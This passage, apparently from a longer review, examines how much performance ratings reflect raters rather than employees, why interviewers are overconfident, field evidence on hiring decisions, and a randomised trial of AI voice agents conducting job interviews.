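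Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, then estimated the size of each influence in two sets of managers, again with seven raters per manager. Individual raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one set and 53% in the other. The managers' own performance, both general and specific, accounted for 21% and 25%. The rater's position in the organisation had a small effect on bosses' and subordinates' ratings and none on colleagues' ratings.

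Hoffman and colleagues thought that these studies had underestimated the effect of position. The model that Mount's team rejected required two bosses to have identical general impressions of a manager, but two bosses may share only part of an impression. Hoffman's team therefore used a model in which each rater had a separate view, and the views of raters at the same level could overlap. They applied it to Mount's data and to the ratings of the 22,420 managers.

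| Share of variance | Scullen and colleagues, two sets | Hoffman and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | 62% and 53% | 55% |
| Rater's position | small | 22% |
| Manager's performance | 21% and 25% | 10.5% |
| Error | 11% and 18% | 14.5% |

The last column adds up to slightly more than 100% because the average for position leaves out self-ratings. Hoffman and colleagues blamed the gap between the two studies on Scullen's statistical method, which can count variance that belongs to the rater's position as the manager's. The studies differ mainly in whether they label the variance that raters share as position or performance. The two combined come to nearly the same total, 31% in Scullen's study and 32% in Hoffman's.

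In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found a problem with Hoffman's approach too. For every manager, Hoffman's team had picked two raters at random from each level and labelled them "1" and "2" without tracking who they were, so the model could not account for the same boss rating several managers.

Jackson's team tracked each rater's identity in two sets of British data. In the first, 1,495 people at a manufacturer rated 392 managers. The managers' general performance accounted for 27% of the variance in scores on single dimensions. Differences in how people at different levels saw the same manager accounted for another 26%, and individual raters' views of particular managers for only 8%. Most of the rest came from people at some levels giving higher scores overall. Individual raters therefore appear to matter far less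 than the earlier studies had suggested.

However, when the same team reanalysed only the supervisors' ratings in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, the individual rater again had a large effect. At the manufacturer, the managers' general performance accounted for 29% of the variance in scores on single dimensions, and rater-related effects for 70%. After averaging over dimensions and supervisors, each accounted for about half. Because the same records can produce such different results, any percentage for the rater's share needs a description of who did the rating and how the researchers combined the scores.

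All of these studies looked at managers, and many of the ratings were meant to help them develop rather than to set their pay. Supervisors agree less about managers than about other employees, so raters probably influence ratings less in non-managerial jobs. The common claim that more than half of a performance rating reflects the rater is still well supported when one person rates a manager.

### What a disagreement can mean

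Calling all of this disagreement "error" assumes that each employee has one true level of performance and that raters differ only because they see it badly. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, write this view as an equation:

X = T + SB + E

Here X is the rating, T the employee's true score, SB the rater's systematic bias and E random error. Lance and colleagues defend a different view, which they call ecological. People in different positions deal with an employee in different ways and see different parts of the work. A boss may see a manager's budgets and presentations, while subordinates see how the manager handles a mistake, so their ratings can differ even if they all judge accurately.

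Raters agree less the further apart they are in the hierarchy, which fits this explanation. Hoffman and colleagues estimated how closely the views shared by raters at one level match those at another, setting aside individual quirks. The correlation was .86 between supervisors and peers, .69 between peers and subordinates, and .55 between supervisors and subordinates. Speer also found higher agreement when both raters supervised the employee directly.

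But people at different levels may also want different things from a manager. A subordinate may rate a manager low for refusing requests for leave, while a boss may rate the same manager high for keeping costs down. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that the cause of the position effects was still unclear. The possible explanations they listed were differences in what raters see, what they mean by good performance and what they want from the manager.

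The ecological argument also does less to explain why two supervisors at the same level disagree, though some of that disagreement could still be legitimate. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who mostly sees an employee with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. To estimate how much this might matter, Jackson and colleagues used a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several simulated work tasks. Between 34% and 38% of the variance in assessors' ratings reflected real differences in how candidates did from one task to another.

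If the same proportion of the rater effects among supervisors were legitimate, the reliability of the overall scores at the manufacturer would rise from about .50 to between .66 and .69. Nobody has measured this proportion for ordinary supervisors, so the calculation shows only how much the reliability depends on it.

### Halo and leniency

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, complained in 1920 that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". One rater's scores on different dimensions correlated at .81, which suggests that this is still true. Some of this halo effect could be accurate, because a capable person may well be good at several things. Other raters should then notice it too, but different raters' scores on different dimensions correlated at only .15. Most of the halo is therefore specific to the rater, whether it comes from bias or from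 the rater's own experience of the employee.

In the supervisors' ratings that Jackson and colleagues analysed, the separate dimensions explained between 1% and 11% of the variance, which is a problem for feedback. An employee who gets 4 out of 5 for teamwork and 3 for communication has little reason to conclude that communication is the weaker skill, because another supervisor might well reverse the scores.

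Leniency also has a large effect. At the manufacturer, differences in how generous supervisors were with everyone accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the team combined the scores. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, point out that training can reduce rater biases but that its effects often fade. They suggest that employers could estimate each supervisor's leniency from past ratings and adjust for it. This is difficult because a supervisor who gives high ratings may be lenient or may have an unusually good team. Employers can't tell which from average scores unless someone else also rates the same people.

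### Ratings and counted output

Supervisors who agree may still share a mistake, so comparing their ratings with counted output, such as sales or units produced, is a useful check. A 1995 meta-analysis by Bommer and four colleagues, *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, found an average correlation of .39 between ratings and objective measures, after corrections. With that correlation, the higher-rated of two employees also has the higher output about 63% of the time.

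Bommer's team concluded that ratings and counts can't generally stand in for each other. The two matched considerably better when they covered the same aspect of the work, so part of the gap arises because they measure different things. For example, a salesperson's figures leave out the hours spent training a new colleague, which a supervisor may notice and value.

The correlation of .39 could reflect errors in the counts as well as in the ratings. A production count, for instance, may miss poor quality. Researchers can check an interview against later performance, but they generally have no ultimate standard for checking the measure of performance itself. A chapter in *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes this as the criterion problem.

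### How errors in ratings affect the evidence on interviews

Random errors in ratings make interviews look worse than they are. Errors that interviews and ratings share have the opposite effect, which the correction for attenuation exaggerates.

The clearest case is a manager who interviews a candidate, hires them and later writes their review. Foster and colleagues point out that this is especially common with interviews. If the manager likes people who speak confidently, both scores will reflect that taste. Suppose neither score reflected how well people work, but a quarter of the variance in each came from this stable preference. The interview would still correlate .25 with the later rating, more than the .19 that Sackett's team estimated for unstructured interviews in 2022. Correcting for a rating reliability of .65 would raise the spurious .25 to .31.

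When different people do the interview and the review, one person's quirks can't affect both scores, but prejudices common in the company still can. If most managers there underrate people with a certain accent, those people will get low scores in both, and the interviews will seem to predict performance. Comparing interview scores with a count of what employees produce might expose the mistake.

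Shared taste could also distort comparisons between interviews and written tests. An interview score can reflect what a future supervisor likes about a candidate's manner, particularly when that supervisor is the interviewer, while a mental ability test score can't. This might explain some of the lead that structured interviews now have over mental ability tests, although the pooled figures don't show how much. Studies that record who interviewed each candidate and who later rated them could test this.

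### The dispute over how much anyone could predict

If a large part of a rating comes from the rater, no interview or test can be expected to predict all of it. Foster and colleagues argue that psychologists should therefore judge selection methods against the predictable part, which they put at about 25% of the variance, based on studies such as Scullen's and Jackson's. A method with an observed correlation of .20 explains 4% of the variance in ratings, or 16% of the predictable part.

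Foster and colleagues made the same calculation for four methods combined: a mental ability test, a structured interview, a personality questionnaire and a measure of emotional intelligence. Together these explained 16.4% of the variance in ratings, or about two thirds of the supposed maximum. They concluded that new tests may add little accuracy, and that developers should focus on making them cheaper or fairer.

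Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, replied that the ceiling is far too low. The 25% covers only what raters at every level agree on across all dimensions. If supervisors agree that an employee is good at the technical work but unhelpful to colleagues, the 25% leaves out that difference, even though it is consistent and potentially predictable. It also leaves out whatever supervisors agree on but subordinates don't see, even though most validity studies use only supervisors' ratings.

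Sackett and colleagues used Jackson's figures to add up every part of the differences between employees that was consistent across raters. The total was 67.7%, or 52.5% if they also treated differences between individual questions on the rating form as error. Using 67.7%, a correlation of .20 explains 5.9% of the predictable variance instead of 16%. Cucina and Hayes (2024) also disputed Foster's argument but agreed that tests and interviews are consistently related to performance.

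Both sides are in effect correcting for unreliable ratings. Dividing 4% by .25 and taking the square root gives a corrected correlation of .40, while dividing by .677 gives .24. Sackett's figure of .677 is much closer to the direct evidence, because the two recent meta-analyses both found a correlation of .65 between different supervisors' ratings. If only a quarter of the variance in ratings were consistent from one supervisor to another, that correlation would be about .25.

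Foster and colleagues are still right that predicting ratings and predicting performance are different tasks. The consistent 67.7% can include prejudices that supervisors share, and Foster's team acknowledges that its 25% can too. Nobody knows how much of either figure reflects real performance. But the choice of ceiling matters a lot to employers wondering whether better selection methods are worth developing. The four methods explain two thirds of the predictable variance by Foster's estimate but only about a quarter by Sackett's, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

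## Laboratory experiments on why interviewers are too confident

Interviews predict job performance modestly at best, but in experiments, interviewers seldom doubt their opinions of candidates enough. Experiments can show why more clearly than company records can. Researchers already know the right answer and control what each judge sees, so they can even deliberately make an interview useless for judging the candidate.

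### Interviews with random answers

In the first of three studies in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before the interview, the interviewers learned the student's age, subject, year and courses. After the interview, they got the student's earlier grade average, and the researchers told them it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university.

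One group of 25 interviewers could ask anything they liked. Another 25 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and got truthful replies. The other 26 had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule, regardless of the truth. The interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

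Suppose an interviewer asks, "Do you study every day?" The last two words start with E and D, which are both in the first half of the alphabet, so the answer is yes. If the next question is "Do you study every night?", the answer is no, because N is in the second half. An interviewer could easily conclude that this is a disciplined student who works early and sleeps well.

Some interviewees worried that the interviewers would notice, but the random interviews went much like the others. Afterwards, the interviewers rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed with two statements about what they had learned.

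| Interview | "Able to infer a lot" | "Got valuable information" | Correlation of predictions with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any questions, truthful answers | 2.80 | 3.12 | .29 |
| Two-answer questions, truthful | 2.72 | 3.00 | .20 |
| Two-answer questions, random after the break | 2.85 | 3.31 | .42 |

The random group had the highest figure in every column, although chance could explain all of these differences.

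Most of the interviewers (68) also predicted the grades of a second student, whom they had not met, from background information alone. These predictions correlated .61 with the actual grades, compared with .31 for the predictions after interviews. The earlier grade average, which the interviewers could see, correlated .65 on its own, so they would have been more accurate if they had used it as their prediction.

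One weakness of this study is that the random group first heard ten minutes of truthful answers, which may have been enough to form an impression. The second study removed this problem by showing another 64 students recorded interviews in which the answers were either truthful or random throughout. On a scale from 1 to 5, the viewers rated both kinds 3.47 for how much they could infer. For valuable information, they rated the truthful interviews 3.66 and the random ones 3.75. The researchers then revealed that half the recordings were random and asked the viewers which kind they had seen. The viewers recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but mistook 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful.

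In the second study, interviews did not reduce accuracy. Predictions correlated .28 with grades when students had watched an interview and .26 when they had not. Earlier grades correlated .37 with the grades being predicted, less than in the first study. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, interviews still lowered accuracy, but nearly all of that effect came from the first study.

The first study also had only seven grades to predict, because its interviewees were five students, two of whom served in two different semesters. If each grade counts once, earlier and later grades correlate .62. Leaving out the student whose average rose from 2.81 to 3.35 would raise this to .84, and leaving out the one who went from 3.32 to 3.80 would lower it to .50. The main significance test accounts for chance in who made the predictions, but not in which seven grades they predicted. The interviewers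 had also had some practice by the time they made the prediction without an interview, because it always came last. The claim that interviews do harm is therefore much less secure than the finding that people think they learn "valuable information" from random answers, which held in both studies.

In the third study, 169 students read about these methods and ranked them by how much they would help someone predict grades accurately. The most common ranking put the free interview first, then the truthful two-answer interview, then the random one, and no interview last. Most students (57%) preferred a random interview to none. In the first two studies, students who met or watched a person predicted no better than students who had only the background information. There is still a case for preferring the random interview, because someone who answers at random has a real voice, manner and way of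 dressing.

### Sensemaking and dilution

Dana and colleagues explain these results with two mechanisms. The first is sensemaking, people's ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. If an answer contradicts the interviewer's impression, the interviewer can adjust the impression or keep asking questions until an answer confirms it.

They give the example of a woman who thought she was five minutes early for a panel interview, when the panel had expected her 25 minutes before. The panel offered her the job on the spot, and one member later praised how composed she had been after arriving so late. Nobody had asked her about the delay. The panel could have read the same calm as arrogance, with just as much evidence.

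The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a similar experiment in 1967. Students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor's answers came from a random list. The students found meaning in the answers even when they contradicted each other.

The second mechanism is dilution, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on good information. Suppose an interviewer forms an impression that has nothing to do with a student's grades, and gives it the same weight as the earlier grade average. The prediction is then half noise, and its correlation with the later grades falls from .65 to .65/√2, or .46. If the impression gets twice as much weight as the grade average, the correlation falls to .65/√5, or .29, which is close to the .31 in the first study.

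The interviewers' predictions correlated between .53 and .67 with earlier grades, depending on the group. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, they would have correlated between .34 and .44 with later grades. The actual correlations ranged from .20 to .42, so there is no sign that the interviewers learned anything useful from the conversation.

### When an interview makes a hiring decision worse

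Dana and colleagues recommend that people who make screening decisions stop using unstructured interviews. Their evidence doesn't fully support this advice for hiring. Earlier grades predict later grades well because they are the same measure taken at a different time, and few employers have a comparable measure for an applicant.

In 2022, Sackett's team estimated the validity of mental ability tests at .31 and of unstructured interviews at .19. If the two scores are unrelated and an employer weights them equally, the combination has a validity of (.31 + .19)/√2, or .35, which is slightly better than the test alone. If the employer had a measure as good as the grade average (.65) instead of the test, adding the same interview would lower the validity to .59. The harm also depends on how heavily the employer weights the interview. With the test at .31, the interview would have to get about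 twice the test's weight before the combination became worse than the test alone.

*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) reports two studies with people responsible for hiring and a third with undergraduates. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, hiring managers looked at pairs of profiles of real airline employees and tried to pick the one who performed better on the job. All of them saw scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw a score from an unstructured interview. The managers who saw interview scores picked the better performer less often and were more overconfident.

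Cangrade, a vendor of hiring software, gives a hit rate for what appear to be the same studies. Hiring professionals who had only the test data picked the best candidate around 70% of the time, and those who also had interview results picked the best candidate significantly less often. If the pairs were drawn at random, a 70% hit rate would require a correlation of about .59 with performance, nearly twice the usual estimate for ability tests. Either the pairs were easier than most real choices between finalists, or the tests worked unusually well at this airline.

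The undergraduates in the third study could bet points on their predictions, so they could lose points by being overconfident. As an invented example, suppose a bet wins one point if the prediction is right and loses three if it is wrong, so that it breaks even at 75% accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure will take the bet, but if they are right only 65% of the time, they will lose 0.4 points per bet on average. In the actual competition, students who saw interview scores were more overconfident and lost more of their bets.

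Kausel's studies answer two objections to Dana's, because the judges in the first two hired people for a living and the outcome was job performance. They also measured overconfidence directly, whereas Dana's interviewers said only how much they had learned, not how likely their predictions were to be right. But Kausel's managers didn't interview anyone. They saw an interview score that someone else had assigned, so the results show what happens when people add a weak score to better ones. Managers who had met the candidates might be even more confident, or might notice something the score leaves out.

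None of these experiments tested trained interviewers asking their own questions about a job they knew well. Such interviewers would probably ask better questions than a student trying to guess a classmate's grades. It is less clear whether they would also be better at judging how much to trust the answers.

### More information and more confidence

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether training helps in a 1965 study, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*. The judges were 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and 6 undergraduates. They read a real man's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

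| Material read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short outline | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood added | 23% | 39% |
| School and college added | 28% | 46% |
| Army service and later life added | 28% | 53% |

The judges were about 7 percentage points too confident at the start and 25 points by the end. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists objected in the early 1990s that experiments like this exaggerate overconfidence by using unusually hard questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Oskamp's questions were hard. Their difficulty may explain much of the gap between confidence and accuracy at any one stage, but it can't explain why the gap grew, because the questions stayed the same.

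Dana and colleagues cite later work with similar results, including a 2007 paper by Hall, Ariss and Todorov subtitled *When more information reduces accuracy and increases confidence*. Miller, Spengler and Spengler write in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (2015) that specialists in clinical judgement now almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence.

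This casts doubt on the common practice of adding another round of interviews when a hiring decision is difficult. Averaging the scores of separate interviewers can help, but a manager who talks to the same candidate for a second hour may become more certain without judging the candidate more accurately.

### The illusion of validity

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed that this kind of confidence arises because people predict the outcome that best matches their impression and feel surer when the impression is consistent. For example, people are more confident that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C.

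To test this, they asked students to predict grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told the students that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, but that the tests in only one pair were highly correlated with each other. The students were more confident in predictions from the correlated pair. This is a mistake, because the second of two correlated tests adds little. If each test has a validity of .30, two uncorrelated tests together have a validity of .42, while two that correlate .80 have a validity of only .32.

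An interview may mislead people in the same way. A candidate's easy manner and well-told story about a difficult client can both come from a talent for conversation, but the interviewer may count them as separate signs of ability.

People also make predictions that are too extreme. Kahneman and Tversky describe a study by Beyth in which students read about a single lesson by a trainee teacher. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how competent the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of how well someone will teach in five years.

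A sensible prediction moves toward the average as validity falls. With both measures in standard deviations from their averages, the best estimate is

predicted performance = r × score

If an assessment has a validity of .30, assessors should predict that a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on it will perform only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Kahneman and Tversky found that experienced assessors on the Israeli army's Officer Selection Board did not make this adjustment. After several days of testing and observation, the assessors predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates at officer training school. They predicted top grades exactly as often as the school later gave them. Their predictions had almost the same spread as the real grades, except that they predicted failure too rarely. Such a wide spread would make sense only if they could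 predict perfectly.

Such predictions can be less accurate than predicting the average grade for everyone. When predictions vary as much as the outcomes, their average squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the outcomes, where r is the validity. At a validity of .30, this is 1.4 times the variance, compared with 1 times the variance for predicting the average. The assessors could still have ranked the candidates somewhat better than chance, since making every prediction proportionally less extreme would reduce the error without changing the order.

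The assessors knew from research that the validity of their judgements was only about .20 to .40. Kahneman and Tversky called high confidence in very fallible judgements the "illusion of validity", and noted that it often persists even in people who know about it. Their example was an interviewer who feels sure about a candidate despite knowing how unreliable interviews are.

Kahneman had experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he helped assess candidates for officer training (Kahneman, 2011, *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*). He watched them in a "leaderless group challenge", in which soldiers who did not know each other had to get a long log over a wall without letting it touch the wall or the ground. The assessors watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt that they were seeing each soldier's true character.

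Every few months, Kahneman and the other assessors compared their evaluations with the opinions of the commanders at the officer school, and each time they found that their forecasts were "largely useless". But they still felt sure about each new group. This is one man's recollection from decades later, and it includes no figures. The commanders also saw only the candidates who got in, and this range restriction would have made the forecasts look worse than they were. But the assessors kept trusting their forecasts because of what they saw on the obstacle field, not because they had noticed this statistical problem.

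### Missing feedback

Most interviewers never get feedback as clear as the army assessors did. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people can stay very confident in their poor judgement over years of experience. Part of their answer was that employers see how the people they hired turn out, but not how the people they rejected would have done.

Suppose half of all applicants would succeed in a job, and an employer hires the top fifth using a method with a validity of .20. About 61% of those hired will succeed. This figure comes from a formula that Taylor and Russell published in 1939. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistics package, describes the formula. It assumes that scores and performance both follow the normal distribution, and divides the share of applicants who would both pass the cutoff and succeed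 by the share who pass the cutoff.

The same formula gives the results for other cases.

| Applicants who would succeed | Validity of the method | Success among the hired fifth | Success the rejected would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | .20 | 61% | 47% |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | .20 | 87% | 78% |

An employer normally sees only the third column. An employer with a worthless method has an 80% success rate if 80% of applicants would succeed in the job, while one with a method that helps has a 61% success rate if only half would. Judging by these rates alone, the first employer will be prouder of its interviews. The fourth column would correct this by showing that the applicants it rejected would have done just as well.

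Even an employer who knew that half of all applicants would succeed would be slow to learn whether a hiring method works. Out of 20 people hired, the method with a validity of .20 should produce about 12 successes, and a method with no validity about 10. Luck typically moves either number up or down by about two.

Memory makes this harder, because people tend to remember how often something happened rather than how often it could have happened. Someone who has hired 40 good employees may remember the 40 without asking how many good employees they would have got by hiring at random.

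The decision to hire can also bring about the success the interviewer predicted. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and serves them better. Those customers then tip more, perhaps only because of the service. A manager who gives a favourite new employee the best projects and the most help may be doing the same thing.

Einhorn and Hogarth built a mathematical model that combined the validity of a judgement with factors such as missing feedback. It showed that people could learn from experience to be overconfident in poor judgement, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions. It didn't show how much of any real interviewer's confidence arises this way. Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Kahneman's group had regular feedback and Dana's students had no experience of hiring to mislead them.

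The waiter could test his theory by giving some supposed good tippers poor service and some supposed poor tippers good service, but he would lose money if the theory was right. An employer faces the same problem, since testing its interviewers' judgment would mean hiring some applicants they had turned down. A Texas medical school had to admit such applicants in 1979, when a new law forced it to take more students.

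*Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) illustrates what an employer might find if it hired people regardless of their scores. In invented data for 1,000 people, with a validity of .19, 67% of those in the highest score band succeeded, compared with 41% in the lowest. If an employer used a method this weak and hired only from the top band, about a third of its hires would still not succeed, and it would never find out that about two in five people in the lowest band would have.

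## Field studies of hiring and promotion

Field studies follow employers making real decisions, so the judges aren't students and have something at stake. But these studies have no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. *Evaluating the Interview* (2012), a blog post about interviewing programmers, considers two ways around this problem.

To test its interviews, a company could hire some of the people who fail them, but the better the interviews are, the more bad programmers it would hire. Two similar companies could instead interview each other's staff and compare the interview rankings with the staff's existing performance reviews. However, they might poach each other's best people, and range restriction would still lower the correlation because everyone interviewed would already have passed one company's hiring process.

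### Google's interview records

In 2013 Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of people operations, told the New York Times that the company had compared tens of thousands of interview scores with how the people it hired later performed, and had found "zero relationship". The one exception was a leading expert who interviewed candidates only for his own specialised field. Bock also said that brainteasers, such as how many golf balls fit into an aeroplane, predicted nothing. He said structured interviews worked better.

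Google published very little of the data behind these remarks, which people often quote as proof that interviews don't work. Bock gave no correlations and didn't say how many candidates had faced brainteasers or how Google had measured their performance.

The records also covered only people Google had hired, out of a very large number of applicants. If a company hires the top tenth of its applicants by interview score, a correlation of .42 among all applicants would shrink to about .19 among those hired, and one of .19 would shrink to .08.

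Selection distorts the figures further when several people interview each candidate. A candidate who gets a low score from one interviewer will usually be hired only if the other interviewers were impressed or the candidate's record is strong. These hires may do as well as anyone else, which would make the sceptical interviewer's scores look worthless even if they were accurate for most of the people the company turned down.

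Google's finding suggests that interview scores didn't predict which of the people it hired would do better. It doesn't show whether the interviews kept out people who would have done worse. The only public evidence that brainteasers are useless is one executive's summary, though the claim is plausible because few jobs involve solving such puzzles.

### Rejected students who got in anyway

In 1979, the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had to take 50 more students late in the season from applicants it had already rejected. This gave researchers a rare chance to follow people whom interviewers had turned down. According to GBH's *job interviews are ineffective or worse harmful* (2017), applicants first had to meet an academic standard, and admission then depended heavily on interviews. These interviews were unstructured.

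DeVaul and colleagues compared the two groups in 1987. They found no meaningful differences in dropout, academic results, clinical performance or honours by the end of medical school and one further year of training, according to Dana and colleagues. The clinical result counts most against the interviews, because clinical ratings cover how students deal with patients, supervisors and colleagues, skills that an interview should reveal better than an exam does.

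How much this proves depends on how far apart the two groups were in the interviewers' ranking. If the accepted students came from the top half and the extra 50 from the bottom half, a validity of .19 implies that the accepted group should perform about 0.3 standard deviations better on average. With only 50 students in one group, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.15, so the study would miss the gap about half the time. If the extra students came from the bottom eighth, the expected gap would be almost 0.5, and the study would probably have detected it. This second case may be closer to what happened, because other schools had probably taken many of the better applicants by then. A validity of .42 would have produced a visible gap in either case.

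The Texas result is therefore strong evidence that these interviews were not highly predictive, but weaker evidence that they were useless. It also comes from only one school. Medical students take the same courses and have to reach the same standard, which may even out differences that would matter in a job with less training and supervision.

Milstein and three colleagues had avoided the problem differently at Yale in 1981. They compared two groups of applicants whom Yale's medical school had interviewed: 24 who were accepted but went elsewhere, and 27 who were rejected and attended the same other schools. Yale's decisions had no relation to how the students did at those schools. This design doesn't need a change in the law, because any school can look up where its rejected applicants went. But with groups this small, luck alone typically produces a difference of almost 0.3 standard deviations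 between the averages, so the study could easily have found no relation even if the interview was useful.

A later comparison gives interviews some support. *Comparison of communication skills between medical students admitted after interviews* looked at how 187 students did in a practical clinical exam. The overall scores of students admitted after interviews were not significantly different from those of students admitted traditionally, on academic merit, but their odds of falling into the group with poor communication skills were only about a third as high. The confidence interval for that figure ran from roughly an eighth to five sixths, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If the benefit is real, interviews may be better at spotting a few people who communicate badly than at ranking everyone else. Students were not randomly assigned to the two routes, so the difference may also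 come from the kind of student who chooses to apply through an interview.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Another way to judge managers' choices is to compare managers who rely on their own judgement to different degrees. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) did this at 15 firms that had introduced a test for a low-skilled service job. The firms kept the exact job secret, but it resembled data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. (Mitchell Hoffman, an economist, is not the Hoffman who studied ratings of managers.)

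The test was an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, thinking ability and situations at work. A formula used the answers to rate the most promising 48% of applicants green, the next 32% yellow and the rest red. Managers saw the colour but could still hire anyone based on interviews and CVs. After testing began, 445 managers hired 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues mainly measured how long people stayed. Half the workers in this job left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

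To measure how often managers overruled the test, the economists counted every pair in which a manager hired someone with a worse colour and passed over someone with a better one. They then divided by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for four places, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two pairs. The worst possible choice, both reds and two yellows, would have produced 22 pairs, so the exception rate is 2/22, or 9%. Hiring two greens, a yellow and a red would have produced eight pairs, for a rate of 36%. The average exception rate among the managers studied was 22%.

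The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. People hired by a manager who overruled it one standard deviation more often than average stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days of a typical 99. The gap between managers near the two ends of the range was about 15%. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired better people.

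This could have innocent explanations. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly seem to have overruled the test. A manager might also have had unusually weak green applicants. The economists compared managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants, and got the same result when they kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as openings.

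They also looked at people whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later one. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow did, a difference that could easily be chance. The gaps were clearer when the manager had hired a red first. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. This is close to the missing evidence about rejected applicants, but it covers only those who were still available and whom the firm later hired.

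Six of the firms also recorded output per hour, for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, but workers the test rated green were also no faster than those it rated red. The study shows that the test predicted who would stay better than managers did, but not that either predicted who would work well.

The study also can't show how much interviews contributed to the managers' mistakes, because managers used CVs as well. These managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

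### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Unlike these studies, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) changed the interview itself, in a randomised trial with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm assigned some applicants to a human recruiter and others to an AI voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, and let a third group choose between them. The AI and the recruiters used the same guide of required questions and could add follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

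Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. These figures include the 5% of applicants who ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI and the 7% of interviews that had technical problems. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they would, and about 60% had thought its interviews would be of lower quality.

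Retention grew more than offers did, so the share of offers that led to someone who stayed rose by about 4%. If the offer rate had risen only because recruiters became more lenient, they would have been hiring weaker applicants, and that share should have fallen. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were also 6% more likely to still be employed after a month.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the extra hires did not come with lower productivity. They attribute the result to the AI's consistency. Recruiters conducting the same interview differ in what they ask and how they ask it, which adds noise to the scores. The AI reduced these differences while still responding to each applicant. This fits the older finding that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

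But both groups used the guide, so the trial did not compare structured interviews with unstructured ones. Coverage differed only slightly, with 42% of the AI interviews and 39% of the human ones covering enough of the required topics to count as comprehensive. The evidence for consistency comes from analysing transcripts, not from randomly assigning applicants to more or less consistent interviews.

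The two groups also differed in whether recruiters had conducted the interviews they scored. Recruiters in the human group had, while those in the AI group scored conversations they had taken no part in. Someone who isn't busy asking the next question may listen better, and may be less influenced by whether they got on with the applicant. The recruiters gave higher scores to AI-interviewed applicants but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Adding a group in which one recruiter asks the questions and another scores the recording would show how much of the benefit depended on using an AI.

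*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that the trial involved one provider, one labour market and one type of job. A month is also a short time to judge an employee. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study, although the firm had no part in the analysis.

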